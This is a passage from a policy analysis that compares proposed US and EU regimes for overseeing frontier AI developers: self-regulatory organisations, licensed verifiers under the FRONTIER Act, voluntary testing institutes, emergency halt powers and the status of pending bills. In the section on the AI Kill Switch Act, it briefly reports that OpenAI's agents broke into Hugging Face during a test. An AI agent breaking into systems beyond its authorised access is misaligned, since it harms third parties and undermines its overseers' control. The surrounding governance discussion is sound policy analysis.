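An SRO can therefore restore only some of the independence that agencies have lost. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could rewrite rules, and would require public comment, written reasons and court review. These constraints would make interference slower and more visible. To help a developer, a President would have to overrule a finding after it was made, whereas at an ordinary agency he could replace the official before they made it.

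### Licensed private verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors, with an annual auditor for large developers and an independent verification organization (IVO) for very large ones. The lowest of its three tiers covers every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These companies would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents.

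An IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, a decision that ARI would reserve for the government. Under the text before the US House of Representatives, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year, which almost any useful medical application would outweigh. Many people would still refuse to accept that risk, and virologists have no special authority to accept it for them. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs, could set minimum requirements for their assessments, but Congress should decide how to weigh rare disasters against ordinary benefits.

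The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models exceed them. But developers are also learning to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the thresholds. ARI's regulator could adjust its threshold and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

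Anthropic has offered lawmakers a competing draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

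### Voluntary institutes and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test models when developers agree, and the developer decides what to do about the results. This works well for faults that are easy to fix, because the company gets free expert help. It's much less reliable when a fix would delay an important release by three months.

The institutes are also easy for governments to change. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and a future secretary could close it without asking Congress. The Act's June draft would have established CAISI in law, but CAISI's guidelines for developers would have remained voluntary.

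The EU AI Office has legal powers, but it is part of the European Commission, which takes the formal decisions. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a biological filter, the office can first discuss them with the developer. The Commission can then ask the developer to improve its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

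This gives the office more power than either institute has. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI companies, so a finding against OpenAI could become a bargaining point in a tariff dispute. Publishing the office's technical conclusion before the commissioners decide would make it more embarrassing to bargain the finding away.

### Who could stop a model in an emergency

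Most of the American proposals include some way to halt a dangerous model quickly.

| Proposal | Who orders the halt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | A provisional order lapses after 45 days, a final one after 90 |
| ARI's plan | Senior officials named in the law | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No other federal body may suspend a model |
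| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Covers only systems that companies offer to others |

Suppose officials learn that a prompt for making anthrax is spreading online and the developer can't block it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model immediately. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. After a suspension, the developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding, and renewing it would require a new one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

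ARI's officials could also act on Friday, but they would have to give a court substantial evidence of severe harm by Monday evening. The order would stay in force while judges considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Under Anthropic's draft, no order would take effect until a judge agreed. Federal judges can hear urgent requests within hours, though officials would first have to assemble the evidence, some of which might be classified. ARI's version seems the best of these, because officials could respond quickly but couldn't keep a model offline for weeks before a judge saw the case.

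The wording of the emergency test matters as much as the timetable. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably expect something more urgent, but Congress could settle the point by saying that the harm itself must be imminent.

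The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event its sponsors were responding to. None of these powers would help much with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them.

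### What happened without a statute

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the public without using any of these procedures. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration did this through export controls, and that it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

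Anthropic's most advanced models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily have brought them back sooner, since a provisional order under it could last longer than that. But the Secretary would have had to state the reasons for the suspension and what Anthropic must do to end it, and the company could have demanded a hearing. Instead, Thomas says, informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell how much the June decision was based on the models' dangers and how much on that dispute.

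The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as protecting military technology. To end improvised restrictions, a law would have to specify how it applies to export controls.

The White House has since tried voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. They took another nine weeks to agree on dates for the auditors and minimum standards. The accord is some evidence that developers will accept outside checks when the President asks, but the government can't fine a company that hires a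 weak auditor or none.

In October the President chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows how a government agency supervises a self-regulatory organisation, and his intelligence staff already have clearances. But his authority over developers comes from the President rather than a statute. A later President could dissolve the force, and a developer that disagreed with it would have no set way to appeal.

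### Where the American proposals stand

By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier developers.

| Proposal | Form | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed verifiers, with government emergency orders | In a House committee |
| Trahan's revision | The same, but the government could assign the verifiers | Summary of 19 November, with no bill text by the end of that month |
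| SAFE AI Act | Compulsory reports and civil penalties | Outline of 19 November |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Introduced on 10 November, in two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government power to shut systems down | In a House committee |
| National AI Charter Act | Government licences | Framework of 1 October, not yet a bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, with halts by a judge | Offered to lawmakers privately |
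| Bessent's plan | SRO under the SEC | Under White House review in July |

The proposals also differ on state laws. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act would override some of them, while Trahan's revision would keep the stronger ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is also writing a testing and audit bill that would let states go further.

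Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

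### The five forms compared

In the table, "existing" means current law or practice, "proposed" means a term in a published plan or bill, and "inferred" means a judgement based on the evidence in the earlier sections. The discovery column concerns lawsuits by people harmed by a model.

| Form | Expert staff | Guaranteed access | Protection from discovery | Foreign sharing | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
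| Government supervisor (ARI's plan) | Proposed: dedicated funds and special hiring powers | Proposed: continuous examination and model tests | Inferred: little for the developer's copies unless Congress adds it | Inferred: possible, but needs a gateway in the law | Proposed: penalties and emergency orders |
| Supervised SRO (Thomas's design) | Proposed: pay close to industry levels | Proposed: compulsory examination of members | Inferred: weak, because private bodies must answer subpoenas | Inferred: easier through its government supervisor | Proposed: extra tests by the SRO, suspensions and large fines by the supervisor |
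| Licensed verifiers (July FRONTIER Act) | Inferred: too few qualified firms at first | Proposed: records, staff and systems, with fines for refusal | Proposed: a FOIA exemption but no bar on discovery | Inferred: difficult, because the bill has no foreign gateway | Proposed: the verifier recommends, and the Secretary can suspend |
| Voluntary institute (AISI and CAISI) | Existing: strong in Britain, thin in the US | Existing: none without the developer's agreement | Existing: CAISI can often refuse a subpoena, but a developer can't | Existing: joint tests with the developer's consent | Existing: none |
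| EU AI Office | Existing: more than 125 people in 2025, many in other roles | Existing: documents, and models on two grounds | Existing: officials must keep secrets, but claimants can ask the developer | Existing: a gateway, with no announced arrangement for frontier models | Existing: fines, restrictions and recalls |

Every form scores poorly in the discovery column because changing who runs the regulator does little to keep a developer's incident report out of a lawsuit. Congress would have to add that protection whichever form it chose. Sharing information abroad also depends more on the wording of the law than on the regulator's form.

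The forms differ most in access, staff and power. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) has the best chance of hiring experienced engineers in the United States, because Congress is unlikely to let civil servants earn what developers pay. A government supervisor has the clearest authority to act on what its staff find. A law could combine these advantages by letting a private body with well-paid staff run the tests and a government official decide what follows, which is close to Thomas's design.

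### Objections to the American proposals

Critics worry most about capture. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit-rating agencies fits an SRO less well than an IVO, because a developer couldn't choose its SRO. But an SRO's members vote on its rules, which bond issuers could not do at a rating agency.

Thomas replies that developers want their rivals examined, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and so at least one member usually gains from enforcing it. That may be true of a rule about biological filters if one company already has a good filter. The argument is less convincing for a rule that every member dislikes, such as a longer wait before release. In that case, the supervisor's power to impose the rule would matter much more than rivalry, and that power works only while the government wants strict rules.

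The shortage of qualified verifiers is a stronger objection to the FRONTIER Act. ARI says no healthy market for IVOs exists yet. OpenAI's federal proposal also depends on outside audits, and Khan argues that the methods for its most important requirements don't yet exist. Issuing more licences wouldn't produce those methods.

ARI would start with government examiners alone. In the second stage, once an official certified that there were enough competent IVOs for a kind of risk, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for that risk. In the third, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another. ARI lists five kinds of risk, so five developers would need 25 IVO appointments in the second stage and 50 in the third, although one organisation could hold several. The government would permanently keep doing some examinations,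 which would let it check the IVOs' work and take over if one failed.

This seems safer than requiring every very large developer to hire an IVO as soon as the licensing rules are ready. A second opinion would also help reveal an overly lenient IVO. But the government would first have to hire scarce experts, and CAISI's history gives little reason to expect that to go smoothly. Nguyen and colleagues say any new body should admit that its early results are provisional, and should certify a developer's continuing procedures rather than one test of one model.

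A shortage of verifiers could also protect established companies from competition. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a few slow inspectors could keep out new laboratories as effectively as a ban. It cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions. The newsletter acknowledges that only the very largest developers would need an IVO. The July text also doesn't require an IVO's approval before a release, so a queue would be less harmful than under a licensing system.

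The risk to new firms is greater under the government plans. ARI's rules would apply to a start-up that had spent $100 million on training, and the American AI Security Act could delay a release by up to 60 days. That delay would hurt a start-up that is running out of money more than it would hurt Google. The regulator could publish its waiting times and review small developers' models first when they were clearly weaker than models it had already tested. Thomas would give start-ups that build frontier models a vote in the SRO, and he thinks the cost of taking part would be small compared with their computing bills.

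Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that differing state rules add to the burden on small firms, and he asks for one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year ban on state rules, calling it "a lifetime in AI". A common reporting form would address much of Schruers's complaint and still let states demand stronger safeguards.

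Congress may be too slow to enact any of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, called the legislative process "frustratingly slow" in September. By then, none of the bills carrying most of the June draft had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even a quick vote would not produce a working regulator soon. If the July text became law in February 2027, the licensing rules would be due that August, and developers would have until February 2028 to publish their frameworks. Congress should leave state laws in force until the federal duties begin, because otherwise neither might apply for a year.

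The government could build some of the structure before Congress acts. Thomas suggests that the President use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law. The developers could draft testing rules together and submit them to CAISI, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models from companies that ignored them. This would give an SRO trained staff and tested rules by the time Congress acted. However, the largest developers might write the first rules, and later members would have trouble changing them.

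Foreign governments may not trust the SRO. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow its rules to serve American customers, but they would get no votes or board seats. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write. A French developer might still suspect that OpenAI and Google had written a biological test that their own models could easily pass. In the long term, Google proposes that each country test its own companies and accept other countries' approvals. European officials would then have to trust an American body funded by the companies it tests.

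Foreign regulators would probably find it easier to work with a government agency that could sign a confidentiality agreement, be held responsible for a leak and let them repeat a test. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could meet most of that need if its government supervisor handled foreign requests. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve places for public-interest groups, because the public is unlikely to trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear.
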